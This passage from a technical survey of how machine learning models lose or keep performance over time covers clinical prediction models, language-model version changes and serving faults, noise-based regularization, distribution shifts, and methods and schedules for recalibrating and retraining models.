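Some models have lost little performance after large changes. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later patients up to 2021. The data covered more than 370,000 hospital cases. None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUROC between years. At one hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to detectably change the models' estimated value for treatment decisions.

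The pandemic did not cause a surge in alerts at these hospitals either. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues contrast this with a sepsis model elsewhere whose alert rate more than doubled, after which the hospital shut it down. A hospital full of COVID-19 patients may have more people at risk, so a doubling of alerts alone doesn't mean the model got worse. But staff can follow up only so many alerts, so too many can make a system unusable even if most of them are right.

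There are reasons to discount the German result somewhat. The tests used archived records, and the team, which includes staff of the software company Dedalus HealthCare, tested its own models. Sepsis and delirium affected only about 1% to 2% of patients, so the tests could have missed a moderate fall in quality. The tests also counted alerts raised at any time before discharge, and much more information is available by then than on the first day. However, an earlier comparison by the team found that the models' average AUROC was 94.2% in live use and 94.8% on old records, which is better evidence of stability than the retrospective tests alone.

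In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied a classifier for 14 chest conditions to 239,235 X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The classifier's average AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave, even though a detector that compared the images and the classifier's outputs over time detected the change.

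Averages can hide larger changes in individual results, though. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, measures averaged over all conditions changed by less than 3%, while results for single conditions changed more. The AUROC can also hide a decline in performance when the outcome is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery at a single centre. Some models kept almost the same AUROC while their balance between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms worsened drastically.

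Errors also don't have to accumulate as a model ages. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports a replay that applied the 2015 version of the score, unchanged, to surveys up to 2023. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. Its calibration intercept was −0.27 in 2017, 0.03 in 2021 and −0.15 in 2023, so it was better calibrated after six years than after two.

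### Which systems get into print

Counting published cases would give a poor estimate of how many deployed systems degrade, because a hospital has more reason to write a paper about a model that fails than about one that works as expected. Suppose 20 of 100 deployed systems degrade badly, and half of the teams running those 20 publish, but only one in 20 of the other teams does. Of the 14 resulting papers, 10 (71%) would describe a failure, even though only 20% of the systems degraded badly.

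Other pressures lead to under-reporting of decline. A company has little incentive to publish its product's decline, and an organisation that never checks its model can't report that it got worse. Selection also affects individual studies. Kopanitsa's study excluded retrained systems, which left the ones that nobody was maintaining, and these are presumably more likely to decline. But it also required a long record of use, so a system that failed and was withdrawn within weeks could not have qualified. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. *High Time for Pathology AI* seems right to call degradation over time a potential risk, not a universal event.

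Routine reports on all of an organisation's systems would help, because they include those where nothing dramatic happened. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) give one in *State of the AI* for the 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic had built and deployed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. They found few earlier reports of this kind.

The most serious problems reported came from the surrounding software and procedures. Weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MR scan, so the software that sends images to the algorithms no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture cut off a prostate algorithm, and the clinic retired it because a similar model was available. A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output. Specialists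 then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes.

Testing the models on stored images would have missed the two routing failures, since both models still worked whenever an image reached them. But the report gives little information about gradual loss of accuracy. It mostly covers usage and technical failures, and the clinic's systematic monitoring began only in 2024.

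### Hosted language models

Some of the best-documented cases outside medicine involve hosted language models, which run on the provider's servers, so users see only the output. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions or the software around it, and a user who notices worse answers usually can't tell which changed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's main models. Both versions were fixed snapshots, so the study measured the effect of OpenAI's updates, not the ageing of an unchanged model. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the widespread attention this result received,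 including headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

All 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper, pointed out that a model could therefore score 100% by always answering yes. The reply tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. It concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed but its ability had not.

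Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites:

| Model and instruction | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-3.5, reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's 84.0% accuracy in March was well above the 50% it would have scored by giving the same answer every time, but much of that margin may have come from easy questions. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it got about 70% of the composites right, only slightly more than the share that can be identified from the last digit. The reply had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which would explain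 why its results showed no skill at all.

The larger change was in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June because it stopped writing out its steps. The same thing happened on a harder exercise, which asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy on this exercise fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The instruction to reason had raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June.

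So the reply's distinction between ability and behaviour holds up. A model gets most of its abilities from its long initial training, which providers rarely repeat. They then adjust its behaviour with cheaper further training called fine-tuning. These tests can't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because a model that doesn't write out its reasoning may still be capable of it. But the quality of the output had fallen for anyone whose product relied on the March behaviour, and such a product can break, as the reply says. On programming questions, for example, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so another program could no longer run the output directly. Chen and colleagues counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was right.

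Changes that large were probably not typical. *ChatLog* (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks at regular intervals, and Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts it found were smaller than 5%. They also say their own study was meant to show that large changes can happen on simple tasks, not to assess the models as a whole. In their tests, GPT-3.5 improved on both number exercises, and GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts.

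Small changes are hard to separate from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same model version the same questions again, its answers changed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. None of the outside studies the paper reviews states the smallest change it could reliably detect. One tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It's hard to say how much of the reversal came from an update without knowing how much that balance varies between repeated tests.

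Sample size limits these audits too. Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 questions, asks 200 different ones two months later, and the model's true accuracy is 80% both times. The two scores will still differ by more than about 8 points one time in 20. Asking the same questions both times reduces this variation, but the provider may have trained on them in the meantime.

### Faults in the provider's software

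Providers have information about their systems that outsiders lack, and a few have explained their own failures in detail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes August and September 2025, when users of its Claude models complained of worse answers. The company attributes the problem entirely to faults in the software that runs the models, rather than to new data or drift in users' requests.

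From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a person writing in English might get a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The third fault could make the system exclude the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

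Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because a fault that affects few requests barely changes average accuracy. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, average accuracy can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected answer is wrong. A test with a few hundred questions is too small to detect that drop reliably. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

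Some users were affected much more than the average user, because once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Other users saw nothing unusual, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

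Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, traces them to three changes in the product:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug then repeated at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
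| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation for two models |

In the first of these, the company deliberately traded some quality for speed, which it later called the wrong choice. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing, and engineers found the drop in quality only when they ran a broader set of evaluations.

These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can verify few of the details. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, others felt the company had dismissed their complaints, and at least one still doubted that all the problems had been found. The accounts are still more credible than a general assurance because they are specific and describe embarrassing mistakes.

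The 2026 case also shows that outside audits can miss a decline in quality. According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use the models. Chen and colleagues ran their tests through OpenAI's API. A similar audit of Claude in March 2026 would have found nothing wrong, even though people using the same models in Claude Code were getting worse answers.

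## When noise or drift makes a model more robust

A fixed model cannot become more robust by processing drifted inputs. Even after a million unusual payments, a fraud filter that nobody has updated would score any payment exactly as it would have on its first day.

Its measured error may fall anyway, because later cases can be easier. Suppose the filter is wrong on 2% of routine payments and 20% of unusual ones. If the share of unusual payments drops from 30% to 10%, the error rate drops from 7.4% to 3.8%. The filter is still wrong on 20% of unusual payments, so the error rate will return to 7.4% if their share returns to 30%.

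Noise and drift can make a model more robust only if someone trains on the varied data or uses them to choose the model or its inputs. Noise in training discourages large weights, random shifts in different periods can partly cancel out, and comparing periods can expose relationships that do not last.

### Training noise as a penalty on large weights

Suppose the right answer is exactly twice the input, and the input has variance 1. A model trained on clean inputs learns a slope of 2. Now add independent noise of variance 0.25 to the training inputs. The expected squared error of a model with slope w becomes

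(2 − w)² + 0.25w²

The first term is the error on clean inputs. The second is the usual increase in error from input noise for a linear model, and in training it penalizes large weights. The sum is smallest at w = 2/1.25 = 1.6.

If the noise in use has variance v, the clean-trained model has an error of 4v and the noise-trained model has an error of 0.16 + 2.56v:

| Noise variance in use | Trained on clean inputs | Trained with noise of 0.25 | Best possible slope |
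|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.72 | 2.00 |

The two models perform equally well at a noise variance of about 0.11. Training with noise makes the outputs worse below that level and better above it, and the improvement is largest when the training noise matches the noise in use.

The trade-off between accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to noise is better when several inputs carry the same signal. With two identical clean inputs, any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the training data perfectly, including 2 and 0. Training with independent noise of variance 0.25 in each input leads to weights of about 0.89 on both. The resulting model has an error of 0.05 on clean inputs. On inputs with the same noise, its error is 0.44, compared with 1.00 for the model that relies on one input.

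*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) extended the result to nonlinear models. Small input noise adds the same error in training as in use, and this error grows with the average squared slope of the model's output. An extra term from the output's curvature becomes negligible near the best fit. Training with small noise therefore gives the same model as training on clean inputs with a penalty on steep slopes, a form of Tikhonov regularization.

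The proof assumes plenty of data, a model flexible enough to fit the average answer, and noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated between inputs.

When training data are scarce, such a penalty can help even if the inputs after deployment are clean. In the example with one input, suppose the recorded answers have random errors with variance 9. A slope fitted to n clean examples then has an average squared error of about 9/n. Training with noise shrinks the fitted slope by a fifth, which changes the error to about 0.16 + 0.64 × 9/n. This is lower than 9/n when n is at most about 20, and higher when n is larger.

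None of this protects a model from drift in general. The penalty makes a model less sensitive to small random errors in its inputs, but it doesn't update the model when thieves move to grocery shops. In the image experiments, too, robustness to artificial noise was a poor predictor of robustness to natural change.

### Random shifts that cancel

Suppose the fraud rate for some type of payment varies around a stable level, and each period's deviation is independent with variance t². If each period has enough records to make sampling error negligible, a forecast based on one past period has an expected squared error of 2t², half from that period's deviation and half from the next one's. Averaging ten past periods cuts the first half from t² to 0.1t², which lowers the total to 1.1t². More records from the same past period would not reduce the error, because they all share that period's deviation.

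Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, applied this idea to whole distributions. Their model divides all possible cases into many small cells and makes each cell slightly more or less common at random, in inputs and answers alike. The average of any quantity in the data then moves by a roughly normal random amount, and its variance is the quantity's ordinary variance times a factor that depends only on the strength of the shift. If a training set gives source k the weight β_k, the excess error is approximately

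(sum over all pairs of sources j, k of β_j β_k C_jk) × difficulty of the problem

C_jk measures how strongly the shifts of sources j and k vary together. With ten independent sources of equal strength and equal weights, the sum is a tenth of its value for one source. If all ten shifted together, pooling them would not reduce the sum.

Their evidence that such shifts occur comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they compared the average product of the two genes' activity levels between tissues. The deviations from the values in one brain region followed a normal distribution, as the model predicts. This is good evidence for the model in that dataset, but it doesn't show that the data reaching a fraud filter shifts the same way over time.

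Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained a model on Californian census records to predict incomes in Texas, then added more and more records from Puerto Rico to the training data. The error on Texans first fell and then rose, while the error for Washington state rose from the start.

The formula can produce both patterns. Suppose California deviates from Texas with variance 1 and Puerto Rico deviates independently with variance 4. A training set with 20% Puerto Rican records has an error factor of 0.8, compared with 1 for California alone. At 40% the factor is back to 1, and at 80% it is 2.6. If the two deviations tend to go in the same direction, the best share of Puerto Rican records can be zero. Jeong and Rothenhäusler chose the weights by matching the mix of about 500 occupations in the target state, which requires no labels from that state. The error then stayed low however many Puerto Rican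 records they added.

*CTRL Your Shift* (2025), which uses the same model for many small datasets, finds that the excess error also grows with model complexity and noise in the outcomes. *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) shows that random shifts with no average direction act as extra variance, so the best model is simpler than the number of records alone would suggest.

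### Trends and lasting changes

Pooling fails when the deviations have a direction. If the fraud rate also rises by d every period, the latest period is one step behind the next, but the average of ten past periods is 5.5 steps behind:

error from one period = 2t² + d²

error from ten periods = 1.1t² + 30.25d²

Pooling ten periods beats using one only if d is below about 0.18t. A trend that small is hard to see because the rate takes more than five periods to move by one typical deviation. At the break-even point, both choices have an error of about 2.03t², but an intermediate window of four periods is again better, with an error of about 1.44t².

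Changes with no trend can still accumulate. In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) assume that each period's distribution starts from the previous one and changes at random, with an average change of zero whatever the previous change was. This assumption, which they describe as having no momentum, rules out a steady trend unless the model already accounts for it, but it doesn't make old deviations disappear. If every step has variance t², the latest period predicts the next with an expected squared error of t², and the average of the last ten periods does so with an error of 3.85t². Pooling therefore nearly quadruples the error, unless the latest period has so few records that sampling error dominates.

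Past records can help distinguish these cases. When deviations are temporary, the squared difference between two periods is about 2t² whether they are one period apart or ten. When random steps accumulate, the squared difference is ten times as large at a gap of ten periods as at a gap of one, and under a steady trend it is a hundred times as large. Real data usually combine these patterns, and a dozen periods may be too few to tell which dominates. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses a somewhat more realistic model, which multiplies a systematic shift in the inputs by a random shift in everything.

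Bansak and colleagues also found a way to limit the damage when labels arrive late. They wanted to predict how well asylum seekers would do in different parts of the Netherlands, but the long-term outcome was known only for older arrivals. Their method first learns from older arrivals how the long-term outcome depends on a person's background and an early outcome. It then predicts the long-term outcome for recent arrivals, whose early outcomes are already known, and learns to make those predictions from background alone.

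For each shift, the error is the strength of the shift times the variance that the inputs leave unexplained. Suppose background leaves a variance of 1.0 unexplained, background plus the early outcome leaves 0.4, and there are two shifts, each of strength 0.05. Predicting directly from the old data has an error of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and the two-step method has an error of 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The second shift adds 0.05 to both because it happens after the latest usable data. The two-step method had substantially lower errors on the Dutch data and on data from an American early-education programme.

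### Relations that do not last

Variation between periods also makes it possible to learn which relations last, which can't be learned from a single period. Suppose payments to newly opened online shops strongly predicted fraud one spring because a single gang was using such shops. In that spring's records, this relation looks as reliable as any other, and it takes records from other periods to see that it comes and goes.

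Say the true weight for this input was 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in three successive periods, and the input has variance 1 and is independent of the others. The squared error it adds in the next period depends on what the weight turns out to be:

| Weight in the model | If the true weight is 1.5 | If it is 0.5 | If it is −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, from the first period only | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.67 |
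| 0.5, from all three periods | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0, from ignoring the input | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Ordinary training on all three periods already gives the unstable relation less weight, and it has the lowest average error if the next period is equally likely to resemble any of them. Dropping the input is better only if its true weight falls below 0.25. A method that keeps only stable relations therefore helps only if the future differs from the past in a particular way, which probably explains why such methods so rarely beat ordinary training on pooled data.

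Casteels and Hellinckx (2020), in *Exploiting non-i.i.d. data towards more robust machine learning algorithms*, tried to favour stable relations directly. Their task was to tell cats from dogs. They grouped the photographs into clusters of similar animals, held one cluster of each species back for testing, and fitted a separate model to each remaining cluster. They then trained a final model with the penalty

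α × (sum over clusters c of ‖w − w_c‖²)

where w_c holds the weights from cluster c and α sets the strength. The AUROC on the unfamiliar animals was 0.817, compared with 0.785 for an ordinary penalty on large weights.

The result is weaker evidence for the idea than it seems. Apart from a constant, the sum equals the number of clusters times the squared distance between w and the average of the cluster weights. The penalty is therefore the same for a relation with weights of 3 in one cluster and −1 in another as for one with a weight of 1 in both. It doesn't specifically target unstable relations, although opposite weights do cancel in the average.

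Casteels and Hellinckx also tuned their own penalty on held-out clusters but tuned the ordinary penalty on random samples. Some of the gain may come from this difference in tuning rather than from their penalty, since held-out clusters better simulate unfamiliar animals. They used only one test split.

### Tests of training on many periods

More elaborate methods have the same aim. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to produce internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every period. GroupDRO focuses training on whichever period has the largest error, and CORAL makes the internal features of different periods similar. When Jeong and colleagues compared models from the Wild-Time benchmark on the yearbook photographs, ordinary pooled training was 80.9% accurate on later photos, compared with 78.0% for IRM, 76.4% for GroupDRO and 75.8% for CORAL. Accuracy varied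 by one to four points between training runs, so IRM's lower score could be due to chance, but none of the three methods showed a benefit over ordinary training.

Madaan and colleagues tested the same three methods in 2025 on four tasks from the same benchmark, and none was consistently best. Simply shrinking the model's weights helped on some tasks. When they multiplied all the weights of the latest language model by a single factor below 1, chosen from past data, it predicted later news text better. The weights had grown each month as training continued, so shrinking them may have acted like a penalty on large weights. On the other benchmark tasks, the scaled model did worse than the unmodified one.

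*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Its method fine-tunes a copy of one base model on each period while limiting how far the copy's parameters can move, then averages the copies using weights based on the path the models took over time. Across seven benchmarks, this outperformed earlier methods for temporal domain generalization by up to 69%.

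That figure is a best case, and outperforming specialised methods means little if those methods perform worse than the latest model. The result doesn't contradict Madaan and colleagues' finding that simple averages of past models did badly. Averaging the weights of two networks makes sense only if they are similar, and Liu and colleagues made sure their networks were similar.

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti tested whether training on all past data prevents decay. For each of many dates, they trained models on all the records up to that date and tested them on all later periods. Nearly every kind of model lost quality. On the yearbook photographs, convolutional networks, which build their features from small regions of an image, lost about 14 points and the simplest network lost 7. Networks pretrained on large image collections, with only a new final layer trained on the yearbooks, lost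 8 to 10 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit the training years most closely are the least robust, so the model with the best test score at training time may be a poor choice. The figures only partly support this. The convolutional networks lost more accuracy, falling from about 93% to 79% while the simplest network fell from 69% to 62%, but they were still far more accurate on later photos on average. The simplest network also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing would be right half the time. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional networks lost about 32%.

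Their point holds better long after training, when the accuracy curves for different models converge and cross, but by then all the models are close to guessing. A model that loses little accuracy over time is still of little use if it was inaccurate to begin with. Among models trained on Amazon reviews to predict star ratings from the text, the one whose accuracy fell least was again no more accurate on later data, on average, than the ones that fitted the training years best.

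### When early variation does lasting harm

Pooling trains a model on all periods at once. When a model trains on them in sequence, the early data can still harm the final result, as Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes over its training set. They tampered with the data, gradually undid the tampering over the first 1,000 passes, and used the full, correct dataset for the last 1,500.

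| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, the same every pass | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the images, slowly growing | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks eventually fit the training images almost perfectly, but the early changes had a lasting effect on their performance on new images. Errors that changed from pass to pass did less harm than errors that stayed the same, presumably because changing errors partly cancel out. The worst result came from too little variety at the start of training, even though none of the labels were wrong in that case.

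Igl and colleagues propose that a network keeps using features it has already learned if they are good enough, even when better ones are available. In a further experiment that supports this, early features that were almost useless for the final task did little harm, while moderately useful ones markedly reduced final accuracy. Training a fresh network only to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images repaired the damage, and the fresh network was as accurate as one trained on correct data throughout.

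The tampering was much cruder than ordinary drift, so these figures don't predict how monthly updates would affect a fraud filter. Madaan and colleagues even found that continuing to train the previous month's language model worked better on future text than restarting from a general model and training it on the latest month alone. But restarting also discarded what the model had learned from earlier months, while Igl and colleagues compared networks that all finished training on the same full dataset.

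Artificially varied training data has a different weakness. A common way to make a classifier ignore an image's orientation is to train it on rotated copies, a form of data augmentation. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared a network trained this way on handwritten digits with one whose structure guarantees the same output for every quarter turn. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 94.0% and 94.6%.

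They then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. Even a slight blend made the augmented network's output depend strongly on orientation, while the built-in guarantee held. The augmented network had apparently learned separate features for each orientation of a digit, which did not ensure that it would treat an unfamiliar shape the same way in every orientation.

Adding an explicit penalty for differences between orientations made the learned invariance hold under drift too, but it cut accuracy on the digits to 87.9%, because it made the network less sensitive to every change in its input, including useful ones. The networks were small and the drift was very artificial, but a test on familiar data would not have revealed the problem.

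### Conditions for a benefit

Noise or drift can make a model more robust if the variation in the training data resembles the variation it will meet later. Noise in the training inputs helps if the inputs in use have noise of a similar kind and strength. It can also help when training data is scarce, because it acts like a penalty on large weights. Drift between past periods helps if the deviations are mostly temporary and independent, and any trend is small or modelled separately. To learn which relations last, a model needs data from several periods in which the unreliable relations changed, and the reliable ones must continue to hold in the future. Varied past data will not prepare a model for thieves who adopt a method that appears in none of it.

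Training a network on correct records pooled from many periods is safer than first training it for a long time on poor or narrow data. After long training on such data, a network may need to be retrained from scratch.

A bank can test most of this on its own records. For each past month, it can train one filter on that month's data and another on the ten months ending with it, then compare their errors on the following month. The comparison should use the error itself, not its increase over time, because a filter that is poor from the start may get only slightly worse.

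## Trials of updating a model with new data

A team whose model has lost quality can update it in four main ways:

| Remedy | What changes | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | One or two numbers applied to the outputs | Hundreds to thousands of recent labels | Collecting the labels |
| Retraining from scratch | Every parameter | A full training set with recent labels | Computing, checking and releasing a new model |
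| Continued training | Every parameter, starting from its old value | New data, usually mixed with old | Less computing, but a risk of forgetting |
| Test-time adaptation | A few parameters, during use | Incoming inputs without labels | Computing on every batch, and a risk of collapse |

### Recalibration

The simplest recalibration adds one number to the log-odds of every prediction. The team collects recent labelled cases, keeps the model fixed, and picks the number that makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate. A second version also multiplies the log-odds by a slope. Neither version changes the order of the cases as long as the slope is positive, so recalibration can't restore an AUROC that has fallen.

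When labels are scarce, recalibrating a model works better than refitting it. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* compared recalibration with refitting the whole score on 250 to 4,000 labels from each later survey. At 250 labels, refitting lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043, and adjusting the intercept did better in all 50 repetitions. About 10% of the students had reported an attempt, so 250 labels contain about 25 positive cases, too few to estimate dozens of coefficients.

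A small sample may not be enough to estimate even the intercept accurately. With 25 positive cases, the intercept has a standard error of at least 0.2, which is larger than the old score's actual error of 0.15 in 2023, so recalibrating on so few labels would probably have made the score worse. With 1,000 labels, adjusting the intercept met the study's standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, and with 2,000 it did so in 92% to 100%.

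Retraining more often doesn't always help. The same paper cites a study of about 13.1 million later visits in which rebuilding a suicide-risk model every year had no consistent advantage. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a trial by Davis and colleagues on kidney injury after heart catheterisation, in which a monitoring procedure determined when and how to update the model. Over six years, the procedure retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and the updated model was better calibrated than either the original or one retrained every year.

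*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* supports frequent retraining. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. The calibration intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without it, which means the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than the unchanged model predicted. Recalibration corrects this kind of error, so recalibration alone would probably have produced some of the gain with less work.

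### When to retrain

A simple calculation shows how the best schedule depends on cost. Suppose the error rate rises by d in every period after retraining, and one retraining costs as much as an extra error rate of c for one period. Retraining every k periods then has an average cost per period of

c/k + d(k − 1)/2

which is lowest at k = √(2c/d). If d is 1 percentage point and c is 10, the best interval is about 4.5 periods. If retraining costs nine times as much, the best interval is only three times as long.

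Real models rarely lose quality this steadily. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore tried to forecast the losses. They define the total cost as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

where α is the cost of retraining relative to getting every case in one period wrong. Their method first measures how well several past models did on later data. It then fits a small regression that predicts a model's error from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and the size of the shift. Finally, it compares the forecast cost of retraining now with that of waiting. It uses the 95th percentile of each forecast instead of the average, as a precaution against bad surprises.

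On records of Australian electricity prices, split into eight periods, the results were:

| Method | Retrainings, accuracy and total cost at α = 0.1 | The same at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5, 75%, 2.24 | 0.1, 68%, 2.69 |
| Retraining when a drift detector goes off | 1.0, 70%, 2.47 | 1.0, 70%, 3.27 |
| CARA, an earlier cost-based method | 0.3, 66%, 2.73 | 0, 65%, 2.78 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6, 83%, 1.93 | 0, 66%, 2.68 |

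The drift detector behaved the same at both retraining costs because it does not take cost as an input. When the cost was high, the best schedule was never to retrain, even though its accuracy was 17 points lower than that of the best schedule at the low cost. When the cost was low, the forecasting method retrained less than half as often as it should have.

The method outperformed the alternatives on six of the seven datasets, but CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays. According to the abstract, the method was consistently better on all seven. Its advantage was below half a percent on three datasets, 5% on electricity, 8% on an artificial dataset and 18% on wildlife photographs, so forecasting seems worth trying but won't always improve results enough to justify the effort.

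Retraining a model on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining it in response to alarms. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of a linear model with a limited number of retrainings. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat two alarm-based rules by about 9 to 16 percentage points after sudden or gradual drift in artificial data. The alarm-based rules did better only when two patterns kept alternating.

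Part of this result comes from a badly set alarm. One rule triggered retraining when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, while the normal rate was 23.8%. Chance moves a 200-case average by about 3 points, so the rule triggered most of its retrainings before any drift had occurred. An alarm worked better in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, where continued training triggered by a drift alarm significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

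Delays also matter. Dasari's simulator could not start a retraining while another was in progress. If a retraining took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, every second scheduled retraining was skipped.

Updating the model after every case had the largest effect in the simulations. With these updates, no retraining policy beat never retraining by a practically significant margin in any of 54 comparisons. But the simulations used a linear model and supplied every label immediately. A bank that learns of fraud a month late has to wait that long to update its model on the case, and neural networks have further problems with continued training.

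### Continued training and forgetting

Continued training adjusts a model's existing parameters using new data. This can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested updating a language model with new data, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first collection and then updated it 113 times, once for each later collection. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the collections up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs roughly two years apart.

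Some of the updates used replay, which mixes old data into the new. Half the text in each update came from the current month and half came equally from all earlier months. Li and colleagues combined this with a learning rate (the size of the adjustments) whose peak shrank from one update to the next. The table gives perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better:

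| Test text | Updates on new text only | Replay and shrinking adjustments | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier months | +8.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| The current month | −1.1% | +1.6% | +3.8% |
| Later months | +15.6% | +16.6% | +17.7% |

Updating on new text alone gave the best results on current text, but made results on older text worse. Replay prevented nearly all of that decline and worsened results on the current month by less than 3%. All the updates together needed 2.6 times less computing than the seven models trained from scratch.

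The comparison somewhat favours the updated model, which by the end had trained on twice as much text as the last model trained from scratch. When Li and colleagues halved the total text, the updated model with replay did worse than the retrained models on both earlier and current months. An organisation that would otherwise retrain every two years does save by updating, but one that needs only one model, at one date, should still train it from scratch.

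The best amount of replay depends on the subject. On current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library, perplexity was 7.3% above the reference with replay and 0.2% below it without. Much of the replayed text was written before the library's release in 2016. On questions and answers about mathematics, which changes slowly, perplexity was 1.9% below the reference with replay and 3.0% above it without.

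### Loss of the ability to learn

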